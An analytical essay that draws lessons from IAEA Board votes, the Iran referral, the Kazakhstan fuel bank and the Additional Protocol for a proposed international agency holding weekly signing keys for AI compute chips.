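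The Board took three years or more to find a state in non-compliance when the state denied the charge and kept talking to inspectors. Much of that time went to investigation, and a state should have a chance to explain itself. But some of the delay was for diplomacy. By November 2003 the agency had reported that Iran had concealed enrichment and reprocessing work for years. The Board deplored this but made no finding of non-compliance, because France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran. It made that finding 22 months later.

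A key-holding agency would more often judge a danger than an old violation, so it could not copy the IAEA's procedure of asking for explanations over several meetings. The seven cases are too few for a reliable average, and they come from a Board with no deadline. But they suggest that a contested accusation will rarely be ready for a vote within a week.

### The Iran votes since 2022

The United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom have sponsored a series of resolutions on Iran. The first two in the table and the later ones before the finding pressed Iran to explain the uranium traces.

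| Date | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 8, 2022 | 30 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| November 17, 2022 | 26 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| June 5, 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| November 21, 2024 | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| June 12, 2025 (finding) | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| November 20, 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| June 10, 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| September 9, 2026 (referral) | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

The final tally comes from ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). None of these resolutions came close to failing. Russia and China voted against all eight, joined by at most one other state, first Burkina Faso and then Niger, both under military governments friendly to Moscow. Support fell by more than a third between 2022 and 2025, but almost all of the lost votes became abstentions.

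Some of the changes reflect turnover, since about a third of the seats change hands each year. Turnover does not explain the rise from 21 to 23 in 2026, because the same 35 states cast both votes. New members take their seats only after the General Conference, which opened five days after the referral. At least two governments must have changed their minds over the summer, while Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed.

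Both sides lobby the undecided states. Iran International reported that shortly before the November 2024 vote, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called his counterparts from Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan and asked them to block the resolution. Burkina Faso voted no, but the resolution passed. The episode suggests that if a board voted on everyone's computing power, ministers would call each other every week before the vote, and smaller states would have valuable votes to trade.

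After the finding, the Board still had to pass a separate resolution to make the referral, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* notes. In June 2026 the Board was still offering only to consider the "timing and content" of a report. It treated an obligation in the Statute as a threat it could hold in reserve. This may have been sensible diplomacy, since the Board could no longer use the threat once it had carried it out. An agency with a key could also threaten to refuse its signature, but it would have to carry out the threat or back down by the end of the week.

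Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the IAEA's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The referral will probably lead to little because Russia and China can veto action in the Security Council, but they have no veto on the Board. A key-holding agency that copied the Board's voting rules could therefore overrule any great power, though the outvoted power might still remove its modules.

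### South Korea, Egypt and the charge of selective treatment

Iran has long complained that the Board judges it by a different standard. Before the November 2025 vote, its ambassador to the agency told the Board that the resolution's main sponsor had bombed nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards, and that members demanding Iran's compliance had never condemned the attack (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). He has a point about consistency, because the Board condemned Israel in 1981 for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. His claim that a Board resolution had closed all the old questions in 2015 is weaker, because inspectors found the uranium traces only later.

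Two cases from the mid-2000s are a better test, because the Board knew of undeclared nuclear work and made no finding of non-compliance. In August 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium with lasers in 2000 and separated plutonium in 1982, without telling the IAEA. Some of the uranium reached 77 percent enrichment, close to weapons grade. In November the Board's chair, summing up its discussion, called the failures a matter of serious concern but noted that the quantities were small and that there was no sign of continuing experiments. The Board did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer it to the Security Council.

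Egypt's case was similar. Early in 2005 the agency reported that Egypt had failed to declare some nuclear material, laboratory experiments and irradiation of uranium and thorium. The Board discussed the report in March and took no further action. Six months later it found Iran in non-compliance.

The small quantities in South Korea do not by themselves explain why the Board did not report the case to the Security Council. The plutonium came to about 0.7 grams, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, but the Board had reported Romania for separating only about 0.1 grams. Romania's new government had wanted the matter made public, while South Korea's government was anxious to avoid a referral.

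Pierre Goldschmidt, a Belgian engineer who headed the IAEA's Safeguards Department from 1999 to 2005, became the best-known critic of these decisions. He argued that the Board should have found both states in non-compliance, even if it then took no further action, because failing to do so set a precedent that other states could use. He also blamed the Secretariat for describing "failures" and "breaches" in its reports without using the term "non-compliance", which left a technical judgment to a political body. He proposed that the Security Council adopt a general resolution in advance, giving inspectors wider powers in any state that the IAEA found in non-compliance, regardless of the state's alliances.

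Defenders of the Board argue that it has legal discretion over whether to report a state. Although the Statute uses the word "shall", the standard comprehensive safeguards agreement says the Board "may" report a state when the agency cannot verify that no diversion has occurred. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Defenders also argue that because South Korea made its disclosures after its Additional Protocol had entered into force, a referral might have convinced other governments that it was safer to keep quiet or stay out of the Protocol.

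The practical argument has some force, since the agency depends on what states choose to tell it, but it does not refute the charge of favoritism. South Korea and Egypt were cooperative and were also close partners of the United States, so we cannot tell from their cases whether the Board was influenced by their cooperation or by their ties to Washington. Iran's concealment was far larger and lasted longer, which would justify harsher treatment under almost any consistent standard. The Board probably had good reasons to treat Iran more severely, but no good reason to leave the other violations without a finding.

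An all-or-nothing signature would prevent the signers from favoring one country's chips over another's, but they could still be selective about which dangers they took seriously. Suppose a laboratory in a popular country and a laboratory in an isolated one both lost control of an AI system for a day. If the Board behaved as it did in 2004 and 2005, it might accept the first laboratory's explanation but begin a worldwide pause because of the second. Goldschmidt's remedy would help here too. The staff could classify incidents by published criteria, and the Board would have to overrule a classification openly if it disagreed.

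### How independent is the Director General?

Any plan to let the staff sign or classify incidents depends heavily on the person who leads them. Under the Statute, the Director General and the staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. But the Director General is also "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board, which consists of governments. The Board appoints the Director General for four years by a two-thirds majority in a secret ballot, and the General Conference has to approve the appointment. A Director General can serve any number of terms, so one who wants another has to keep the support of two-thirds of the Board.

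When all 35 members vote, a two-thirds majority is 24 votes, so 12 states can block a candidate. In July 2009 the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano won the final ballot by 23 votes to 11, with one abstention. His 23 votes were exactly enough because the abstention reduced the votes cast to 34 and the threshold to 23. If the abstaining governor had voted against him, he would have lost. Western states mostly supported him, while many developing countries preferred his South African rival, Abdul Samad Minty.

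In late 2010, WikiLeaks and its partner newspapers published leaked American cables that made the division worse. In one, from October 2009, US diplomats in Vienna reported that Amano had told their ambassador he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. Another described the months before he took office as a chance to shape his thinking. The cables also suggested that Washington was pleased to see him replace Mohamed ElBaradei, whom it had tried to remove.

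The cables are good evidence of how the United States saw Amano, and reasonable evidence of what he was willing to say to a government whose support he needed. They are weaker evidence about the agency's findings. Diplomats like to report success, and a newly elected official has reasons to reassure the largest contributor. In 2011 Amano published more detail about suspected Iranian weapons research than ElBaradei had, as Washington wished. But after President Donald Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, Amano's agency kept reporting that Iran was observing the deal's limits, which did not suit Washington. None of this shows that Amano falsified anything, but it does show why Iran could plausibly tell other states that the agency had taken sides.

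Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, succeeded him in December 2019. In November 2025 Argentina nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General, to replace António Guterres, who is due to leave at the end of 2026. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Security Council's recommendation, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate. Those five also sit on the IAEA Board, where three sponsor the Iran resolutions and the other two vote against them. The General Assembly had encouraged candidates with UN posts to consider stepping aside during the campaign, but Grossi stayed on. In September 2026 he reported to the Board on Iran two days before it voted on the referral.

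From the day of his nomination, Grossi therefore had a personal reason not to offend any of the five, whether or not he got the job. The direction of any bias is hard to guess. A candidate who needs both Washington and Moscow gains little by favoring one of them, and might become cautious instead. Grossi was not especially cautious about Iran that September, when he called the loss of access "a matter of serious proliferation concern", according to the Jerusalem Post. But if he had been running an agency with a key, every decision to sign or refuse would have affected governments that could end his candidacy. An agency could easily guard against this by limiting its head to a single long term and banning them from seeking other international posts during it and for a few years afterwards.

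An agency holding AI compute keys would also have to plan for the sudden loss of its leader. IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano died in office on July 18, 2019, and the Board designated an acting Director General a week later. Chips that need the agency's signature every week could stop running during such a gap, so a deputy would need the authority to sign from the first day.

### Voting every week

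The Board's rules would allow it to meet every week. It must be able to function continuously, and any member can ask for a meeting. Meetings normally require 72 hours' notice, which the chair can waive in exceptional circumstances. The Board held a special session on March 2, 2026.

The governors might know too little by the time they voted. They normally receive the agenda and supporting documents at least 72 hours before a meeting. For a decision on Friday, the staff would have to send out their evidence by Tuesday, and 35 governments would have three days to study it and instruct their representatives. That might be enough in an ordinary week, when the staff report nothing unusual and the Board approves the signature without a vote, as it approves most things now, but it would be very little time to judge a warning that an AI system was about to become uncontrollable.

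Several harmless IAEA rules would become dangerous if the Board had to vote for each signature that keeps AI chips running. Any governor can move to adjourn the debate, and a simple majority can agree to do so. Adjourning changes nothing at the IAEA, but at an agency holding compute keys it would stop the chips. The rule against reconsidering a rejected proposal for four months without a two-thirds majority would be worse. A bare majority could reject a signature and begin a pause that only a two-thirds majority could end early, unless the rules treated each week's signature as a new proposal.

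How the votes are counted would also matter. Suppose the Board split on a decision to sign exactly as it did on the eight Iran resolutions, with votes in favor counting as votes to sign.

| Rule for signing | Votes needed | Iran tallies that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | 12 to 17, depending on abstentions | 8 of 8 |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 15 to 22, depending on abstentions | 8 of 8 |
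| Majority of all 35 members | 18 | 8 of 8 |
| Two-thirds of all 35 members | 24 | 2 of 8 |

Under the last rule, only the two resolutions from 2022 would have passed, and the referral of September 2026 would have failed by one vote. If the Board had to vote to keep the world's AI chips running, twelve states could stop them by abstaining. The same rule looks better if the staff sign every week by default and the Board votes on whether to stop the signing, because 24 governments would then have to vote for a pause. But when the danger is real, there may well be only 19 or 20 willing to do so in time.

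These figures apply to chips only if governments would vote on chips as they vote on Iran, which is doubtful. A distant country loses almost nothing by abstaining on Iran, but one whose hospitals and banks run on AI would be more likely to take a side on chips. The blocs might also differ. For example, the United States and China oppose each other on Iran, but both would lose a great deal of computing power in a pause and might vote together against one. The IAEA's votes are better evidence that blocs will form and last for years than of which countries will be in them.

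A key-holding agency therefore seems to need a standing instruction to sign and a quick way to override it. The IAEA Statute allows the Board to set up committees, and the new agency could let a small committee refuse to sign for a week or two until the full board meets. That would fit the evidence better than 52 full votes a year, but it would make the choice of committee members extremely contentious.

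### Who would be "most advanced" in AI

A board on the IAEA's pattern would reserve its permanent places for the leading AI states, and which states those were would depend on how leadership was measured. The United States and China would qualify under any measure. If the measure were training the most capable models, it would be hard to find eight others in the same class. Counting chip production would favor South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Counting data centers would bring in countries with cheap power and ample capital, such as the Gulf states, while counting researchers would help the United Kingdom, Canada and France. The rule that every area gets a designated seat would add states like Brazil and South Africa, whatever the size of their AI industries.

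Copying the IAEA's membership rules could also leave an AI agency controlling chips whose main manufacturer, Taiwan, had no vote and no formal duty to cooperate. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it has had no place in the IAEA since the agency recognized Beijing's government in 1971. Israel, which has a strong chip-design industry, has spent decades without an area group.

In 1982, according to Mayhew, Spain proposed avoiding the argument over criteria by giving designated seats to the states with the most nuclear generating capacity, as verified by the IAEA, so that the list would update automatically. Few other members took up the idea. An agency that inspected data centers could calculate an equivalent figure for computing power. But governments could then gain votes by building data centers, an incentive that conflicts with the agency's purpose of slowing AI development.

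Designated seats would create a sharper conflict of interest on an AI board than they do on the IAEA Board. The five nuclear-weapon states hold some of the most secure seats on the IAEA Board, but the non-compliance findings they vote on concern other states. On an AI board, the most advanced states would be voting on whether to stop their own chips, and they would have more to lose than any other member. Excluding them would hardly work, since they could refuse to install the modules. A compromise would be to give them seats but not a majority, as the IAEA does, and to forbid them from choosing their own successors. The first treaty would have to include these limits, because members with permanent seats would have little reason to accept them later.

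## The fuel bank: the IAEA as a holder that releases by rule

The IAEA owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium (LEU), the starting material for most reactor fuel, in a storage building in eastern Kazakhstan. If a state loses its normal supply, the Director General can sell it some of this uranium under criteria that the Board approved in advance, without a Board vote on the sale. This is the closest the agency comes to holding a key. An agency could use the same arrangement to act faster than its board. Governments would debate the conditions once, and an official would apply them afterwards.

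### Why governments set it up

Most countries with nuclear power buy their enriched uranium, as Harvey notes in *From Theory to Reality*. A government that fears its supply could be cut off for political reasons has a reason to build its own enrichment plant, and a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make uranium for bombs. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, called for a system that would guarantee fuel supplies while limiting the spread of such plants. About 12 proposals followed over the next four years, according to Arms Control Today (2015).

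The proposal for the fuel bank began in September 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, pledged $50 million with the backing of the investor Warren Buffett. The pledge depended on the IAEA raising another $100 million and approving the reserve, according to NTI's *IAEA Board Agrees to Create International Nuclear Fuel Bank*. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves NTI-supported fuel bank* (2010) lists the matching funds: $50 million from the United States, €25 million (then about $32 million) from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. The last pledge came in March 2009, and NTI extended its original two-year deadline three times before the IAEA Board voted.

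Many developing countries suspected that the fuel bank's real aim was to keep them from enriching uranium. Some early versions of the plan had required recipients to give up enrichment, as Horner recounts in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. The final plan dropped this requirement and stated that access to the LEU "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel cycle. On December 3, 2010, 28 Board members voted for it and none against. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent.

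A year earlier, the Board had approved a similar reserve at Angarsk in Russia by 23 votes to 8, with three abstentions. Of those eight opponents, four abstained in the vote on the new bank, Pakistan stayed away, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. The concession may have reduced opposition, but it also removed most of the bank's leverage, because a state can buy the LEU and still build an enrichment plant.

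Filling the bank took another nine years because the IAEA had to negotiate with Kazakhstan, build the storage facility and arrange transit through Russia and China. The French company Orano delivered 32 cylinders on October 17, 2019, and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom delivered the remaining 28 on December 10, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2019). The stock is enough for one full core of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three partial reloads (Jawerth, *Fully Stocked and Operational*), and the world has about 440 power reactors.

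The IAEA owns the uranium, but the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, where it is stored, has the main responsibility for its safety and security. The agency has even less control over the Angarsk reserve. Under the procedure the IAEA describes, the Director General would approve a request and then ask Russia to deliver the LEU to St. Petersburg. An agency could divide control of a compute key in the same way, with its staff deciding whether to release it and a host government keeping the hardware, but the host could then refuse to cooperate.

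### How a release would work

Suppose that a country with one large reactor buys its LEU from a neighbor, which stops deliveries during a border dispute. The country looks for another seller and finds none. It applies to the IAEA, and the Director General checks the request against five criteria, all of which the IAEA requires:

1. Exceptional circumstances affecting availability, transfer or both have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant.
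2. The state cannot obtain LEU on the commercial market, from another state or by any other such means.
3. The IAEA's most recent Safeguards Implementation Report concluded that the state had not diverted declared nuclear material.
4. The Board is not considering any issue about how safeguards are working in that state.
5. The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and safeguards under it will apply to the LEU from the bank.

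If the request passes, the state signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. The Ulba plant prepares the cylinders, which go by train to a facility that can turn the LEU into fuel. The state may use the LEU only in a power reactor and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the IAEA agrees. The Director General keeps the Board informed but does not need its permission. The resolution on the Angarsk reserve states that the Board does not have to authorize releases "case-by-case", as Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*.

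An official can check the safeguards agreement, the annual report and the Board's agenda by reading documents, but must use judgment to decide whether the circumstances are exceptional and whether the state has nowhere else to buy. The neighbor in the example might insist that it stopped deliveries because the buyer had not paid. Pierre Goldschmidt, the former head of safeguards, saw this problem in the 2009 draft, which covered only disruptions unrelated to technical or commercial matters. In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2009), he doubted that the Director General could decide whether a disruption qualified, because the IAEA does not know what fuel contracts contain. The contracts typically leave disputes to three arbitrators, who can take months or years to rule.

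Under the published criteria, the Director General no longer has to rule out a commercial cause, which should make the decision easier. The criteria also fix two other weaknesses that Goldschmidt had identified. Under the draft, any safeguards agreement that covered the LEU would have been enough, so nuclear-weapon states and states outside the NPT could have applied. A state would also have been excluded only if the Board had a specific report on it, whereas now any safeguards issue before the Board is enough to exclude it.

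His main objection still stands. He wanted the agency to confirm that it had no indication of *undeclared* material or activities in the state, but the criterion on diversion covers only declared material. A state where inspectors had found undeclared uranium could still qualify unless the Board took up the matter. The annual report can also be rather old. For example, a request in May 2027 would normally rest on the report for 2025.

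The criterion about the Board's agenda gives governments an indirect way to block a release. South Korea would have failed it in November 2004, when the Board was discussing the country's undeclared experiments, even though the Board never found it in non-compliance. Iran, whose enrichment program was causing the most alarm, would have failed it from the start because its case was before the Board in 2010, so the bank could not have supplied it.

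### Nobody has asked for the fuel

The bank seems to have made no sales. The Ulba plant reported that nobody had requested any LEU since the bank became operational in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, and no request has become public since that report. The store is apparently in good order. Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) describes a September 2025 review in which three IAEA staff members and three outside experts concluded that the plant had taken all the necessary safety and security measures.

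The IAEA designed the reserve to be used rarely, so the lack of requests does not necessarily mean it has failed. But one would also expect no requests if the bank made no difference. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several European countries that depended on Russian fuel looked for other suppliers and found them on the commercial market, so they did not need the bank and would not have qualified for it. No government is known to have given up plans for an enrichment plant because the bank existed.

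The bank shows that governments can agree on criteria and let an official apply them, even after years of suspicion. It also shows that the IAEA can buy a valuable stock, transport it across several borders and maintain it. No one yet knows whether a Director General would approve a sale over the protests of a powerful supplier. If that supplier were Russia, the agency might also have to move the fuel through Russian territory. The agency has a transit agreement with Russia, but Russia has never had to honor it against its own interests.

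An agency with a compute key would gain experience much faster than the fuel bank, because it would have to sign every week. Within a year, operators would know whether it signed on time, but they would still know nothing about how it would behave when it had to refuse. It might have no record of refusals until the first real emergency, just as the bank has no record of sales.

### Suspending assistance

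The IAEA has more experience withholding than releasing. Article XII of the Statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), lets the Board suspend assistance to a state that has failed to correct a violation within a reasonable time. For persistent violations, the General Conference can suspend a state's membership rights by a two-thirds majority on the Board's recommendation.

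On June 10, 1994, the Board suspended all non-medical assistance to North Korea, which was obstructing inspections. Three days later, North Korea announced that it was leaving the agency. In 2007, after the Security Council had restricted nuclear cooperation with Iran, the Board stopped or limited 22 of the agency's 55 projects there. Iran didn't need those projects to enrich uranium, and it continued to do so.

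In 1981, by contrast, the General Conference suspended assistance to Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. The attack was a serious matter for the agency, but Israel had not diverted any material under safeguards. Article III of the Statute forbids the agency to attach political conditions to its assistance that are incompatible with the Statute, yet a majority of members could still use assistance to punish a military attack. Governments would be much more tempted to do this with compute keys, because every country would take a threat to stop the world's AI chips seriously. A treaty that lists the permitted reasons for refusal would help only if someone other than that majority could enforce the list.

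### Why larger custody plans failed

The IAEA's founders expected it to hold far more than one reactor core's worth of material. In 1953, Eisenhower proposed that states contribute uranium and other fissile material from their stockpiles to an agency that would store and protect it. The Statute still requires such depots to withstand bad weather, sabotage and "forcible seizure", and the agency must not concentrate large amounts in any one country or region. The same principle would be sensible for the hardware that holds a compute key.

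Article XII also allows the agency, in projects under its safeguards, to require states to deposit with it any plutonium or other fissile material they recover beyond their current needs. The agency must return the material promptly when the state requests it for a permitted use. Member states have never used this provision. From 1978 to 1982 a group of experts tried to design an international plutonium store based on it, but could not agree on what counted as excess or on the conditions for its return. Countries that planned to use plutonium as reactor fuel did not want an agency questioning their fuel plans, while others wanted proof of need before every release. In 1997 nine countries settled for a weaker arrangement, under which they publish figures on their civilian plutonium and keep it themselves.

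The much more ambitious Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international authority a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. It drew on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee wanted the authority to spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have plants too. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the UN, added that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

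The plan failed mainly because each side wanted the other to take the greater risk first. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors before it had a bomb. The Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying existing weapons first, and it refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in the last days of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

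The fuel bank avoided these problems because no state had to hand over anything it wanted to keep. Donors gave money, and companies sold uranium at a price they accepted. A compute-key agency would instead take partial control of machines that states and companies already own, so politically it is much closer to the Baruch Plan. Governments would probably argue again about who goes first, because a country that installed the modules early would depend on the signers while its rivals did not. Governments may still accept outside custody in particular cases. In June 2026 RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* named Kazakhstan as a possible custodian for Iran's uranium under a deal with the United States. But that would be one state making a concession in return for other concessions, not a permanent rule for every state.

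### Applying the bank's method to chips

A key-holding agency could write its own list of conditions for signing. For example, the head of the agency might have to sign whenever inspectors had completed their scheduled checks and no developer had an unresolved loss of control over an AI system. In most weeks, the staff could confirm both conditions in an hour, and the Board's slowness would not delay the signature.

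Copying the structure of the bank's criteria would be a mistake, however. The bank refuses a request if any one of the five is unmet. This is reasonable for a last resort, because a wrongful refusal hurts one buyer, who can appeal to the Board or keep looking for a seller. A missing signature would stop everyone's chips. Suppose that an agency also had five conditions, and that through errors or missing paperwork each of them wrongly appeared to be unmet in one week out of 1,000, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistaken refusal in a year would be

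1 − 0.999^(5 × 52) ≈ 0.23

or 23 percent, from one signer alone. Late paperwork should therefore lead to an inspection or a fine, and only evidence of a grave danger should block the signature. A condition like the one about the Board's agenda would be especially risky, because governments could stop the chips just by keeping a complaint under discussion.

Fixed criteria also work better for fuel than for AI because the dangers of fuel are roughly known. The people who wrote the bank's list could draw on decades of experience with diversion, and Goldschmidt still found a gap in the list. With AI, the danger that justifies a pause may be one nobody foresaw when writing the rules. A strict rule would then oblige the head of the agency to keep signing. If the treaty let the head refuse for unlisted reasons, one person could halt most of the world's AI computing. That person would need far more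 protection from governments than the IAEA's Director General has.

A reasonable compromise might be to let the head refuse for an unlisted reason for one week, with written grounds, and to require the Board's approval for any longer pause. A mistaken weekly signature expires after seven days, whereas the IAEA cannot undo a mistaken sale once a reactor has used the bank's fuel. But seven days may be too long if a danger is growing quickly. The Director General has never had to make a decision on anything like the scale of a worldwide pause. Even a wrong decision about the bank's entire stock would affect about one reactor in 440.

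## How the IAEA learns what a state has not declared

The head of an agency can refuse to sign only after somebody has found the danger, which may be in a data center that no government has declared. In 1991, the IAEA learned that its inspections could completely miss an undeclared site.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement had been in force since 1972. About twice a year, inspectors went to Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, to check the reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied. Some of it was highly enriched uranium. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors again found all the fuel in place.

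By then Iraq was several years into a secret program to enrich its own uranium. It relied mainly on calutrons, which use large electromagnets to bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter uranium-235 lands apart from the uranium-238. The United States had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and then given them up as wasteful, so few people were looking for them. Iraq did some of the development at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter, and built a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

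Ordinary safeguards had little to do with the discovery of Iraq's secret enrichment program. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991, acting on US intelligence, they caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying parts for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium, and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the program within two weeks. Iraqi officials later also admitted to a crash plan, begun in 1990 and interrupted by the war, to make a bomb from safeguarded fuel before inspectors could react.

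The comprehensive agreement covered Tarmiya on paper. The IAEA's model text applies safeguards to all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" in a state, and gives the agency the right and obligation to ensure this. But routine inspectors could go only to agreed points in facilities the state had declared. States also did not have to describe a new plant until about six months before they brought nuclear material into it, so Iraq could have built most of an enrichment plant without telling anyone. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan had wanted these limits when governments negotiated the model text in 1970 and 1971, because they feared inspectors would disrupt their plants or take commercial secrets. AI companies would probably ask for similar limits for the same reasons.

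The Carnegie Endowment (2012) distinguishes between the accuracy of a state's declaration and its completeness. The comprehensive agreement was meant to show whether the declaration was accurate. Iraq's declaration was accurate enough about the fuel at Tuwaitha, but it left out an entire industry.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The Board closed some of the gaps without new treaties. In 1992 it asked states to describe new facilities as soon as they decided to build them, and in 1995 it approved environmental sampling at places that inspectors could already visit. Wider powers needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to add to its safeguards agreement.

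A state with an Additional Protocol must describe both its nuclear material and the industry around it. According to NTI, this includes mines, fuel and enrichment plants, waste sites and every building on a nuclear site. The Arms Control Association (2026) adds places that hold no nuclear material, such as research laboratories and workshops that make centrifuges. The state must also submit its general ten-year plans for the nuclear fuel cycle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The first declaration is due within 180 days, and the state then reports its exports of certain equipment every quarter. These reports let analysts compare governments' accounts. If one country reports shipping centrifuge parts and the buyer has declared no use for them, the IAEA has reason to ask the buyer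 about them.

The protocol then lets inspectors seek answers in person, through what the IAEA calls complementary access. According to a fact sheet by the US nuclear security agency, NNSA (2020), inspectors may visit any declared nuclear site, mine or waste store to check for undeclared material or activity, and may go elsewhere if a question or inconsistency comes up. They must give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already on the site. Governments must issue them one-year, multiple-entry visas, which prevents a state from delaying an inspection by holding up a visa.

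The agency may not check declarations mechanically or systematically, so it needs a reason for each visit outside the nuclear sites. A state can cover equipment or restrict inspectors' route to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

Twenty-four hours would be very little time to empty an enrichment plant, and even an empty building can hold evidence of enrichment, because uranium dust is extremely hard to remove completely. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloth and send the samples to laboratories, which look for uranium particles too small to see. The proportions of isotopes in a single particle can show that somebody enriched uranium to a higher level than the state declared.

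According to a video described in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The images can show construction, traffic and steam from cooling towers, but not what is under a roof. Syria hid a reactor in the 2000s by putting a plain square building around it and running the cooling water through underground pipes.

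### The broader conclusion

The IAEA draws what it calls the "broader conclusion" when it finds that *all* of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Analysts must first look for hidden activity and find none, which may take many years. Morocco's protocol entered into force in 2011, but the IAEA did not draw the broader conclusion for Morocco until its statement for 2024.

The latest figures come from the IAEA's report for 2025, which the Board discussed in June 2026. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*. It had also drawn the conclusion for 75 states the year before. A state can lose the conclusion through no fault of its own. The agency again could not draw it for Ukraine because conditions outside the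 country's control kept inspectors from some of its declared material.

In mid-2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, of which 144 also had an additional protocol. The 144 included the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose protocols are weaker or narrower. According to the European Union, Guinea and Somalia brought protocols into force in 2026, which should bring the total to 146.

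About half of the states with both agreements have the broader conclusion, 29 years after the Board approved the model protocol. Most of the others are under no particular suspicion. But at that pace, a key-holding agency that needed the same confidence about every country before vouching for the world's chips would still be unable to do so after 29 years.

### Who stays out, and why

The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) has no entry for Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria or Venezuela. At the end of 2024, another 12 states had signed a protocol but not brought it into force, including Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia, which all signed in 2005. Iran, which signed in 2003, applied its protocol voluntarily for five years until February 2021.

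According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, Brazil argues that it already has a substitute because it and Argentina inspect each other through a joint agency. The argument is serious because neighbors with a history of rivalry have good reason to look closely, but the two countries could also agree to overlook something. Brazil has also wanted to protect its centrifuge design. Egypt objects to accepting more inspections while Israel remains outside the NPT. Either government could refuse for these reasons even if it had nothing to hide.

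Saudi Arabia is the most worrying case. Its leaders have said since 2018 that they would acquire a nuclear weapon if Iran did, and until 2024 the country relied on an outdated safeguards arrangement for states with almost no nuclear material. The Arms Control Association says earlier talks on US nuclear cooperation failed because Saudi Arabia refused to accept the Additional Protocol or to give up enrichment and reprocessing. In July 2026 the two governments signed an agreement that did not require Saudi Arabia to do either.

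To get that far, the Trump administration had to waive a US law that restricts such agreements with countries that have not accepted certain international safeguards (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and it offered a bilateral safeguards agreement instead. IAEA inspectors would get the protocol's 24-hour and two-hour notice periods, but only at sites where the two countries cooperate. DW reported that the US Energy Department counted nonproliferation among the deal's aims. The deal gives inspectors more access than the comprehensive agreement alone, but a secret plant would presumably be somewhere else, as Tarmiya was, and the protocol was designed to find such plants.

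Other suppliers had used the same leverage. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members sell nuclear technology, made the protocol or a regional equivalent a condition for exporting enrichment equipment, though its guidelines are not binding. Belfield's proposed export rule for AI chips would cut off supply to any country that failed certification. An exporting government that badly wanted a customer or an ally would face the same temptation to make an exception.

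### Special inspections

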